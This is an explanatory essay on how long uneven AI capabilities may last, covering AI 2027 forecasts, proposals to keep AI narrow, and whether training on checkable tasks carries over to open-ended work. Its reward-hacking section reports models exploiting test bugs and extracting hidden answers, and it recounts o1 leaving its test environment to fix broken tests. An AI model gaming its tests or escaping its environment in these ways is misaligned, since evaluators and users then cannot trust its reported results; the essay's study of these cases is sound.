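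OpenBrain gets past this weakness with methods that existed in 2025. It pays people billions of dollars to record themselves solving long tasks, and it trains Agent-2 almost continuously on games, coding and research problems. Agent-2 triples the pace of progress. In March 2027 the company has a superhuman coder, an AI that codes as well as the best human in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. A superhuman AI researcher follows within months, and by the end of the year there is superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. In one ending the company keeps racing, and AI with goals of its own kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other it slows down for a few months, changes its methods and avoids this, partly by luck. In both, the stage when AI codes brilliantly but needs careful management lasts about a year.

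Eli Lifland, one of the authors, explained the choice of 2027 to the podcaster Daniel Filan (2026) in *50*. He said Kokotajlo had thought models were already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, so developers mainly had to train them for those. When they published the scenario in April 2025, the authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

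The second half of the story moves quickly because AI speeds up the remaining research. The AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, estimates how long human researchers alone would take to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, without more computing power for training. It gives a 15% chance that no further work would be necessary, and otherwise a median of four years, with an 80% interval from 1.5 to 10. It also estimates that a superhuman coder would make progress on algorithms five times as fast. Four years of work would then take under ten months, and ten years of work would take two years. If the coder sped up progress only 1.5 times, four years of work would take two years and eight months, and ten years of work would take nearly seven. The phase could therefore still be short even if the estimate of remaining work is far too low, but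 the forecast depends heavily on how much AI speeds up the work.

### The revised forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project has changed its dates several times. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December 2025, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the original model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. But they started looking for alternatives to time horizons, because nobody knew what length of task would correspond to full automation of coding, or whether any finite length would.

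In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 10, 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress much. Roughly, this means a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. This second milestone matters more to whether uneven ability is a short phase, because an AI that was superhuman only at AI research would be about as uneven as an AI can be.

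Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this they calculated a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI, which puts reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Under the most aggressive version of their own model three months earlier, a speedup that large had less than a 4% chance. They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

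| Assumption | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| AI's research judgment keeps improving at its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| The automation of Anthropic's research tasks continues on trend | Late 2027 |
| Each gain in general capability adds more to research speed than the last | July or December 2027 |
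| AI research feeds on itself, in a simple model of the process | Sometime in 2027 |
| The group's own model is right, given a 1.7-fold speedup by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because they rely heavily on the same recent acceleration, much of it at one company. Lifland and colleagues wrote the update quickly and say it may contain modeling errors, though they think these are very unlikely to change the main conclusions. They also say the staff estimates may be too high, and they could not determine why their earlier model had been so wrong. The February date deserves the least trust because it comes from that earlier model.

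Other people read METR's findings differently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and warns against planning as if the date were certain, since small differences in acceleration can shift it a lot. Without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

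Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but became less comfortable with the conclusions people drew from them, as he explains in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). One reason is that Anthropic probably also gave its researchers more computing power for experiments. In one model, doubling the usual growth rate of that computing power would make progress 24% faster even without any extra help from AI. His more important objection is that faster AI research shows only that AI is good at AI research. Becoming good at everything else may require data from other fields, and METR's report has no evidence about how hard those data are to get.

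Data on ordinary use also count against the *AI 2027* scenario. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the scenario with figures from inside OpenAI and Google on the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. The tasks in the scenario were more than 100 times as long. Research can still move faster than in the scenario, even with task length far behind, if people get a great deal done by giving agents many short tasks and supervising them. A company's research could then accelerate a lot before its agents could work alone.

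### Delays and lasting states

Toner objects that all these forecasts skip over the period before their endpoint. *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* quotes Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute, who is wary of people who extend a solid trend to its endpoint and assume that what happens on the way hardly matters. Toner's main example is a chart by Aschenbrenner that labels GPT-2 a preschooler, GPT-3 an elementary schooler and GPT-4 a smart high schooler, with an automated AI researcher further up the line. Because the chart gives each model a single grade, it can't show uneven ability. She would rather ask which abilities arrive first and how long the gaps between them are, because the order affects who gains power, who is angry, and who can steer what comes next. She also doubts that a drop-in remote worker will appear before AI has transformed workplaces in other ways.

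People who expect jaggedness to disappear can accept most of this and still deny that the uneven stage will last. Slower progress would postpone the end of the stage, but something else would have to prevent it from ending at all. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, which they later revised to about 75%. At 65%, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of during 2027. The scenario itself allowed that the events of 2027 might take up to five times as long.

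This is a good answer to anyone who treats a missed date as proof that agents have stalled. But five years is long enough to pass a law or train people for a profession, so a phase of that length isn't short for a legislature or a university. The two camps would also nearly agree on how long it will last, because Toner expects people to spend 5 to 10 years exploiting AI's strengths.

The answer also assumes that more research can overcome every obstacle, and slow feedback might delay a million automated AI researchers as much as anyone else. Aschenbrenner's discussion of data shortages offers a way around this. He wrote that a language model in training skims a textbook, whereas a student reads a few pages, discusses them with friends and tries problems until the material makes sense. Since people need far fewer examples than a model does, a more efficient way of learning must exist, and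 automated researchers could look for it. Nobody knows how long that would take, but agents would stay unreliable for decades only if the search kept failing.

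## The view that AI should be kept narrow by choice

Even if researchers learn to make general agents reliable, people could decide not to build them. Supporters of this view think society should develop strong AI tools for work such as drug discovery or teaching, and hold back AI that can do almost any job by itself. Many of them expect companies to build such agents soon if nobody stops them. An essay in Prospect magazine objects that almost everyone in the industry treats AGI as inevitable, and that most discussion of it leaves out the choice of whether to build it.

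Some people favor a mild version of this to protect jobs. Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker?* (2026) describes a proposal for AI that helps teachers, patent examiners and electricians' assistants do more. The proposal calls for governments to nudge developers toward such tools, out of concern that economic incentives and business habits favor AI that replaces workers. In August 2026 the journal Nature published a similar plea, *Why we must stop talking about artificial general intelligence*. Nudges alone wouldn't produce a jagged-capability world, though, because paying for better tools doesn't stop anyone from building agents. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk nonprofit, wants limits that governments can enforce.

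### Aguirre's case against general agents

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) reads the letters of AGI as autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy is acting without much oversight, generality is the range of things a system can do or learn to do, and intelligence is how well it does them. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human but can do nothing else. GPT-4 was general but mostly acted only when instructed.

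Each of these systems lacks at least one of the three properties, which makes it easier to control. The car can't do financial work, and GPT-4 needed a person to act on its advice. Aguirre thinks only humans currently combine all three properties at a high level, so an AI that did would be the first technology able to replace people outright. Narayanan similarly remarked that an agent can have only two of three desirable properties. He was describing a technical limit that he expects engineers to overcome, whereas Aguirre wants the law to keep a similar limit in place.

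Companies and governments are racing toward AGI partly to gain power, but Aguirre thinks they would lose power to it as people handed over more and more decisions to systems they couldn't follow. He fears that people would eventually lose control of AI altogether, but many of his other worries would remain even if AI always obeyed. Obedient AGI could leave a few companies in charge of most of the economy, or make weapons of mass destruction easier to develop. A great power could also start a war if it believed that another was about to gain a decisive advantage from AGI.

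Aguirre thinks people would give up little by stopping short of AGI. AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computing power that GPT-4 did, so limits on the largest models wouldn't affect systems like it. Physics departments already have physicists, who would gladly use better tools. Developers could also use half of a model's computing power for general training and half for training on a narrow range of tasks. He expects this to produce superhuman skill at those tasks and nearly human ability at everything else, so the jagged capabilities would be deliberate.

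Aguirre accepts that cures for diseases would take longer, and that this is a real drawback. He argues that a society can still build AGI later if it waits, but may not be able to recover from a mistake if it rushes. This argument is strong if the danger is large, but less persuasive to someone who puts the danger at one in a million and has a disease that AGI might cure.

### Computing caps, liability and licences

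Aguirre would enforce limits mainly by controlling computing power. Software is easy to copy across borders, but advanced AI chips are expensive and depend on very few suppliers. Only ASML makes the machines needed to etch them, and TSMC manufactures most of them. Aguirre proposes capping the total computation that goes into a model's output, including its training, at 10²⁷ operations (single additions or multiplications), which was more than any developer had used as of March 2025. He also proposes limiting a running system to 10²⁰ operations per second. By his estimate, OpenAI's o3 model needed about that speed to solve hard visual puzzles as fast as people do.

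The chips could help with enforcement. A chip could do a fixed amount of computing and then stop until a regulator, or the company that sold it, sent a coded permission to continue. It could also prove its rough location by answering a message from a nearby station. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick enough answer means the chip can't be far away.

Aguirre would add strict liability for AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent. Under this standard, which the law applies to explosives and wild animals, developers would have to pay for any harm their system did, even if they had been careful. Every company involved in producing the system would share the responsibility, and executives could face criminal charges in the worst cases. A developer could avoid the stricter rules by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or small, or that it had strong enough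 guarantees of safety. Aguirre expects most companies to prefer building systems that qualify for this exemption.

Licensing would take longer to set up and would depend on how many of the three properties a system had. A "safety case" is a developer's documented argument that a system is safe enough.

| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in none of the three | No requirement | No requirement |
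| Strong in one | No requirement | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on the use |
| Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing a limit on the risk of major harm, plus an off switch that nobody can remove |
| Above either computing cap | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited on the same terms |

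These rules would have more immediate effects now than when Aguirre wrote them. He counts GPT-4 as strongly general and o3 as strongly intelligent. He counts a system as strongly autonomous if it can do complex, many-step tasks with little supervision, or if someone could easily make it do so. The leading AI companies now sell general models that write software, browse the web and work in the background, and several of these would probably count as strong in generality, intelligence and autonomy. The strictest licences, which in early 2025 would mostly have applied to future products, would now apply to products that many people use at work, and a government might have to take some of them off the market.

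In *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, a May 2026 episode of the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Aguirre again argued for purpose-built tools, with liability, limits on access, external guardrails and international cooperation.

### Drexler's many services

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that progress in AI doesn't depend on general agents. If it did, keeping AI narrow would mean giving up much of that progress. Superintelligence was usually pictured as a single mind pursuing its goals. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed looking instead at how people produce AI systems and what those systems do. People produce them through research and development, and the systems provide services by performing tasks.

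Drexler derives the rest of the argument from this in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, his slides for a January 2019 workshop. AI can automate tasks, and research consists of tasks, so AI can increasingly automate the research that produces new AI. Better AI then speeds up the next round of research. Eventually this process could supply a service for any task people want done, which Drexler calls "comprehensive AI services". In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2018 EA Global talk, he said that "comprehensive" serves the same purpose in this term as "general" does in AGI.

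Suppose a hospital wants to detect a rare disease from a new kind of scan. In Drexler's picture, automated research would produce a diagnostic service for it, and the service wouldn't need goals beyond reading scans. The system of research and services as a whole would be able to handle new problems. People could still order agents where they were useful, but agents would be one kind of product and wouldn't drive progress.

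Drexler described his account as mostly descriptive and only partly a recommendation. In the talk he called services the short path to superintelligence, so he wasn't predicting slow progress. Shah (2019) adds in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a summary of the report, that on this model an intelligence explosion could come before anyone built a single general agent. The model therefore fits poorly with a world where AI's capabilities stay uneven. Services that covered every task would also cover managing a company or supervising other services, which would leave AI as a whole without gaps.

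The forecast has held up only in part. AI is automating more of its own research, as Drexler expected, but the best systems are general models, each of which one company trains and then sells for thousands of uses. In a later restatement, *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*, he accounts for language models by emphasizing systems made of many parts. Aguirre cites Drexler's original model in support of a similar design, in which people combine AI with ordinary software. The whole would be general and capable, but no single component would come close to AGI, and people could monitor what passed between the parts.

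### The Foresight Institute's Tool AI scenario

In August 2025 the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes beneficial technology, published *AI Pathways*, by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers. *AI Pathways* describes a society that has taken this route, where advanced AI is often narrow in scope and speeds up progress without replacing human judgment. The scenario depends on people choosing to scale up tools rather than agents. A companion scenario imagines decentralized technology with a strong emphasis on defense. Petrini and Erkers interviewed economists, AI researchers and others, including Aguirre, and added forecasting questions about milestones. The questions stay open until 2030.

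Besides technical limits, the scenario includes national and regional funds that would own shares in AI infrastructure, fleets of robots and automated factories, and pay dividends to citizens. People who lost wages to automation would still have some income. Keeping AI as a tool would not keep everyone in their present job, and poverty would remain a problem in the scenario. Erkers also discussed the trade-off between safety and speed in the Future of Life Institute podcast *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025).

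Nearly all the experts interviewed for the project preferred a future like this, at least for the near term. A reader of the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum was surprised, because only one of 39 people in a survey he had run there wanted to ban AI agents, though he noted that his question implied a permanent ban. One of the project's authors replied that the experts mostly saw Tool AI as an interim solution and might have answered very differently about being locked into it forever. They liked it because society could still develop AGI later, when it was better prepared.

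Neither group is a fair sample of the public, but the two groups may not disagree much. Even sympathetic experts seem to want a pause before general agents, and a pause wouldn't have to last decades.

### Whether tools would stay tools

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that tools will lose to agents because agents are better. He defines a tool as an AI that only classifies, predicts or advises, so a person has to approve and carry out every action. This puts tools at a commercial disadvantage. A driver using a map app still has to drive, while a self-driving car would let her sleep. A shop whose staff approve every reply to a customer will be tempted to stop approving them if a rival's agent replies at once.

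Gwern also thinks agents will be more intelligent than AIs that only answer questions. He regards every problem as a reinforcement learning problem, in which a system tries actions and learns from the results. Agents can also learn how to learn, so they should overtake AIs that don't act.

The commercial half of Gwern's argument has held up well. Aguirre himself thought that AI assistants had remained tools largely because they weren't competent enough to do more, and companies began selling agents as competence improved. The half about intelligence is harder to judge. A theorem prover can learn by trial and error with a proof checker, without acting in the outside world, so it can become superhuman at its task and remain a tool. The argument is stronger for jobs such as sales or management, where trying something may be the only way to find out whether it works.

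Developers might also create agents without meaning to. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for the AI risk book If Anyone Builds It, argues that AI tends to become more driven as developers train it to be more effective. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix broken tests. That example is a good reason for regulators to test what a model does and ignore how its maker describes it. It is weaker evidence against narrow tools, because o1 was a general model that researchers had given a task and the means to act.

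An AI used only as a tool might even recommend that it be given more control. *Tools want to become agents* considers asking an AI for the best plan to achieve some goal with the resources available. The AI is one of those resources, perhaps the most capable one, so the best plan may be to put it in charge. A hospital manager who asked how to shorten waiting lists might learn that the AI should do the scheduling. She could still refuse, but she would then have to use a plan that was less likely to work.

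Anyone can also turn a sufficiently capable tool into an agent. A short program can pass a model's answer to a web browser, return the result to the model, ask what to do next, and repeat until the job is done. Some researchers find it reassuring that agents are often a thin layer of software around a model that learned mainly by predicting text, but this is a problem for regulators because customers can add the layer themselves.

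Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable AI that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training models to be bad at planning, or to avoid questions about what to do. Either would make the tools less useful, for example to a programmer who wants help with a large project. He also hopes that developers could prove mathematically that a system has certain properties, such as that a human can always shut it down. AI is now extremely good at proofs, so a jagged-capability world would be well equipped for this. But someone would first have to state exactly what "under control" means, and Kruer thinks hardly anyone can write that kind of specification.

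This objection applies less to purpose-built tools than to general models with restrictions added. AlphaFold, for example, predicts protein structures, and a short program could not make it manage a company's finances.

### The price of restraint

How hard it is to hold agents back depends mostly on how well they work. *AI in 2035*, another hopeful scenario, assumes no fundamental leap toward AGI and that generally useful agents will remain about ten years away. In that world, a firm that commits to tools gives up little. Most of its competitors don't use unsupervised agents either, because the agents' mistakes would cost more than the wages saved.

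Strict liability works well under these conditions. Suppose an agent would save a firm $50,000 a year but has a 10% chance each year of doing $1 million of damage. A developer liable for that damage would expect to lose $100,000 a year, but the firm would pay at most $50,000 for the agent, so the developer wouldn't sell it. If the chance of damage fell to 1%, the expected loss would be $10,000 and the agent would be worth selling. Liability therefore keeps unreliable agents, which few firms would trust anyway, off the market and allows agents to be sold as they become reliable.

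Aguirre would accept some of this, since he wants companies to wait until they can make AGI trustworthy and controllable. But a court can't easily make a developer pay for concentrating power or starting an arms race. Once agents work, only licences and computing caps could keep them out of use because of those risks, and every firm and government would have something to gain by cheating.

Agents are already useful enough that keeping AI narrow would mean giving up some benefits. After their recent gains on freelance projects, we would lose much more by banning them now than we would have in 2025, and the loss will grow if agents keep improving.

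Aguirre thinks that at least the United States and China would each have to decide, for reasons of their own, not to build superintelligence. They could then reach an agreement with other countries and set up an agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. He points out that armies have chosen not to develop cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, but admits that the world has a poor record of stopping major powers from developing a technology they badly want.

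Computing caps would also become harder to enforce. Aguirre cites research on image recognition in which the computing needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most capable models, a system that needed 10²⁷ operations to train this year would need about 10²⁵ in five years, or half of what GPT-4 took. Regulators would have to lower the cap a hundredfold to block such a system, and then police far smaller groups of chips.

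Meanwhile, the permitted tools would keep improving. *LLMs as a planning overhang* warns that strong planning tools would speed up progress once agents arrived, so someone who broke the rules after ten years might get a much more capable agent than someone who broke them today. The post assumes that people will build agents whatever the rules are, and suggests speeding up work on agents and slowing down work on planning tools, nearly the reverse of Aguirre's policy. That makes sense only if enforcement is hopeless. Aguirre thinks even temporary limits would give people time to learn whether a controllable AGI is possible, and then to decide together whether they want one.

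## Whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to open-ended work

Unless someone deliberately holds agents back, how long the uneven phase lasts depends heavily on whether models that get better at mathematics and code also get better at open-ended work that software can't grade. If they do, developers can keep training on mathematics and code and expect other abilities to improve too. Otherwise, developers need a separate training method for each kind of open-ended work, and for some kinds nobody has a good one.

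### How training on checkable rewards works

Training on checkable rewards starts with a language model that has already learned to predict text. The model attempts each problem several times, and the attempts differ because it picks each word partly at random. The checker typically gives 1 for success and 0 for failure. In a common version of the method, the training algorithm then compares each attempt with the average of its group:

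Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

where rᵢ is the score of attempt i and r̄ is the average score. The algorithm adjusts the model so that the word choices in attempts with a positive A become slightly more likely, and those in attempts with a negative A slightly less likely.

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The average is 0.25, so A is +0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need a huge supply of problems that the model solves only some of the time, and harder ones as it improves. Mathematics and programming have plenty of such problems, and checking answers takes so little work that a model can make millions of attempts.

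The algorithm also doesn't need an example of a good solution. A model can stumble on a method that no human has used, and training will reinforce that method if it works. This is one reason why models' skill in code and mathematics can exceed the human level.

The score applies to the whole attempt, so the algorithm doesn't separate the steps that made it succeed from the rest. It strengthens useful and useless steps alike, and the useful ones gain an advantage only over many problems. Some of what the model learns this way is specific to the subject, such as a trick for a certain type of equation. But it may also learn to check a result before submitting it, or to drop an approach that isn't working. Those habits would help with almost any job, and they are the main reason to expect skill to carry over.

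### How reward hacking arises

In the formula, r is whatever the checker outputs, and no term represents what the developers wanted. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a hard programming task. Ten solve it, and another ten copy the expected answers from a file that the developers forgot to hide. All 20 get the same score, so training strengthens both approaches. Copying may eventually become the more common approach, because it works on every task with the same flaw, while a real solution may be useful for only one task.

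METR (2026) found shortcuts like this in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR counts a model as cheating if it raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software, and its estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how it treated these attempts. These results come from testing, so they don't prove that training on checkable rewards caused the cheating, and METR notes that prompt wording can also affect how often a model cheats.

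Reward hacking makes skill at checkable tasks carry over less well to open-ended work, even when it does no other harm. Skill at finding hidden tests doesn't help a client who has no tests. The nearest equivalent in open-ended work is producing something that looks finished but isn't, which a busy client may not notice for a while.

### Rubrics and model judges

Developers can try to extend the method by replacing the checking program with a written rubric. Someone lists what a good answer should contain and gives each item a weight. A second model, the judge, reads the attempt and decides which items it satisfies. If cⱼ is 1 when the attempt satisfies item j and 0 when it doesn't, and wⱼ is the item's weight, the score is

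r = Σwⱼcⱼ / Σwⱼ

and training continues as before. A rubric for Toner's summer-camp problem might give five points for covering every week, three for staying within the budget and two for including a friend's camp. A plan that failed only on the friend would score 0.8. But a plan could score a perfect 1 and still have a parent drive across the city at rush hour every morning, because nobody thought to write that down. A rubric is a kind of specification, so Kruer's complaint about the labor of writing specifications applies here too. It applies less strongly, though, since a rubric for training only has to point the model in the right direction on average.

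The method also depends on a judge that recognizes good work. Philosophy is a hard test for such a judge because it has no answer key. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) therefore rates arguments instead of conclusions. People who disagree about free will can often agree that a particular objection misses the point. The dataset contains 951 critiques of texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Human experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on several qualities, including how central its target was, how strongly it attacked that target, and whether its claims were correct.

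One of the texts is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critique of this argument is that the first premise already contains an "ought". The critique sounds clever but is wrong, because that premise only describes what Aunt Dahlia believes. The moral claim comes in with the second premise, which implies that all her moral beliefs are true. Three experts rated the strength of the critique at 0, 0 and 0.1, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 rated it at 0.9. A training run with Opus 4 as its judge would therefore have rewarded a mistaken critique.

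More capable models were generally better judges, which is encouraging for using them in training. But letting a model reason at length before answering usually didn't help. Developers taught models to reason at length largely through checkable tasks, so this is some evidence that skill at those tasks doesn't carry over to open-ended work, at least for models from 2025 with a simple prompt. Worked examples in the prompt did make the models think more thoroughly and avoid some errors.

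Cooper and colleagues also suspect that a judge could do well on their data by recognizing the researchers' style rather than the quality of the arguments, because critiques written by models are disproportionately weak, while the long ones that the researchers wrote are almost always strong. A model trained against such a judge might learn to sound like a philosopher without arguing any better. Human ratings would guard against this, but they are slow. Each rating took 5 to 15 minutes even for short texts. At ten minutes each, the dataset's 1,458 ratings would have taken about 240 hours of expert work, whereas a program could score that many coding attempts in about an hour.

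### What small models learn and lose

Researchers can rarely tell which skills a large model has learned to reach a high score, but they can find out in a network small enough to test exhaustively. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, trained such networks on a game with two layers. In each round, a network sees four weights, each in one of five slots. Only the total weight in the first slot matters: a high total turns a hidden switch on, a low total turns it off, and a middling total leaves it unchanged. When the switch is off, the next round has a 1/2 chance of a low total and a 1/4 chance of a high one. When it is on, these chances are reversed. In training, the network was scored only on predicting the chances, which requires some grasp of the totals (the lower layer) and a memory of the switch (the upper layer).

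Tsiokos then measured how often a simple statistical reader could recover each slot's total from the network's internal state. For the first slot, accuracy rose from 26–37% before training to 97–98% afterwards. For the other four, which are never needed for the prediction, it fell from 24–37% to 5–10%. In a second version of the game, where any slot might matter, all five totals became readable. The networks seem to have learned only as much arithmetic as they needed to score well.

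Even the skill that training scored failed in some cases. The average error was tiny, but on some specially constructed sequences the predictions were about as wrong as if the switch were in the opposite position. A predictor that ignored every earlier round would have had a smaller worst-case error.

A network could also lose a skill it already had. Tsiokos took a component that computed all five totals perfectly and continued training it on the prediction alone. After one update, it got all five right on only 13, 2 and 11 of 128 boards in three runs. Continuing to train it on the totals too largely prevented this loss. Other networks mostly had the skill but made little use of it in the prediction. When Tsiokos fed their computed totals directly into the prediction, the number of boards they misread fell by a factor of 1.3 to 17.

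If large models behave like this, a coding model will learn to pass its tests and may neglect qualities the tests don't measure, such as readability. But it is far from certain that large models do. These networks have about 40,000 parameters, the experiment used one family of games with three runs per condition, and Tsiokos says larger systems have yet to be tested. Large models also start with broad knowledge from text, and their developers can mix old tasks in with new ones.

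A model can also fail at the easy version of a task it has mastered. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, trained a language model from scratch on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order. The model could then solve 99.9% of randomly scrambled boards it had never seen. Given a board one move from the solution, it made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on an already solved board, where it only had to stop. It assigned its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%, so its confidence didn't indicate the errors.

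Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the training puzzles probably included no such board as a starting position. Every training solution passed through nearly solved boards, but only at the end. The model learned by imitating solutions, not from a checker's rewards, so its failure is evidence about gaps in training data more than about rewards. Adding easy boards would probably fix the failure. In an office job, though, nobody can list the missing cases in advance, and a manager who has watched a model do something hard will naturally assume it can do something easy.

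*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) argues that, for human work, much of the missing data may be in people's heads. AI learns mostly from what people write and do, which leaves out much of how they notice their own mistakes, change strategy or work out what someone else is feeling. The paper calls these functions "cognitive dark matter" because they shape behavior but are hard to infer from it. The test suites that leading developers published with three recent models also largely omitted these functions, so the developers had little reason to notice the gap.

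Mineault and colleagues asked several leading models to build a web app for practicing chess endgames with checkmate in one move. The models could write hundreds of lines of valid code, including a board with draggable pieces, but they often filled the app with illegal positions. Anthropic's Claude Code kept using the failing approach even though it had already imported a chess library that could have caught the error. This example doesn't fit a simple split between checkable and open-ended work, because the legality of a chess position is easy to check but the models didn't run the check.

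The paper proposes training AI on records of how people think, such as eye movements, brain activity and descriptions that people give aloud as they solve a problem. Large brain datasets so far mostly cover vision and language, which AI already handles well. The proposal is plausible but untested at this scale. Training on checkable rewards may be an easier way to get some of the same benefit. It should encourage models to check their work, because attempts in which a model catches its own errors score higher.

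### METR's judgment tasks

METR's earlier tests provided little evidence about open-ended work because, as the newsletter Understanding AI points out, their tasks were well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify. In November METR published results from a wider set of tasks, including some that depend on judgment, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

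One of these asked models to design new AI evaluations for METR's own researchers. A program can confirm that an evaluation runs, but only an experienced researcher can judge whether its results would be informative. METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This task probably drew on the dataset that METR (2026) had used in September to test Claude Opus 5.5.

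Models did improve at designing evaluations. A year earlier, METR rated their designs "clearly below the bar", and it now rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Presumably a design can clear this bar and still not be worth using. It would help to know how many human researchers' designs would count as useful, since many research ideas fail.

These results rule out the most optimistic version of carry-over, in which judgment improves as fast as checkable skill, since the length of software task that models could complete was doubling about every four months over the same period. But judgment also rose from clearly below the bar to slightly above it in one year, which is hard to explain without some carry-over, unless developers trained for judgment directly. METR has only a few judgment tasks, as Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*,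 so nobody can extrapolate a trend from them with much confidence. Sayash Kapoor, who expects AI to behave like a normal technology, told MIT Technology Review that the models' shortfall didn't surprise him, but that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

### The Remote Labor Index

The best evidence on the other side comes from freelance work. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 with 240 projects that freelancers had completed for paying clients, in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The projects took the freelancers about 29 hours on average. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver finished work. Human evaluators then judge whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good as the freelancer's.

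Many of the failures behind the original top score of 2.5% were crude, such as corrupted files or missing parts. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. No program marks these projects, so the rise in scores is much better evidence about open-ended work than another record in mathematics would be.

However, the projects are more self-contained than most jobs. The client has written down what they want and supplied the files, and the agent delivers once. The index leaves out work that requires talking to the client or working in a team, which Toner expects AI to struggle with.

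Part of the rise may also come from fixing checkable mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that a project passes only if its files are sound and complete and its design is good, and that the two are independent. An agent that gets the files right 5% of the time and the design right 50% of the time would pass 2.5% of projects. If it learned to get the files right 83% of the time while its designs got no better, it would pass about 41%. The real numbers are surely different, but gains from fixing checkable mistakes have a limit, which is 50% here, so further large increases in the index would be harder and harder to explain without better judgment.

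### What failure looks like now

When the files in an AI's work open and the facts are right, the remaining failures are harder to describe. One of the jobs Mollick gave Fable 5.2 before its launch was to turn a small USB keyboard with light-up keys into a game console. He knew of no public instructions for this. The model read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to use the lights, knob and joystick, and wrote six playable games on its first try.

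Mollick also told the AI to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes a month of his time. It screened 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sellers about parks and water projects before local governments asked for bids. To produce the first issues, it read public agendas from 201 city and county governments. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students. But he stopped the trial before launch, and some of the infrastructure the plan relied on didn't exist yet. Finding out whether anyone will buy the service takes months, far longer than the afternoon a professor needs to judge a business plan.

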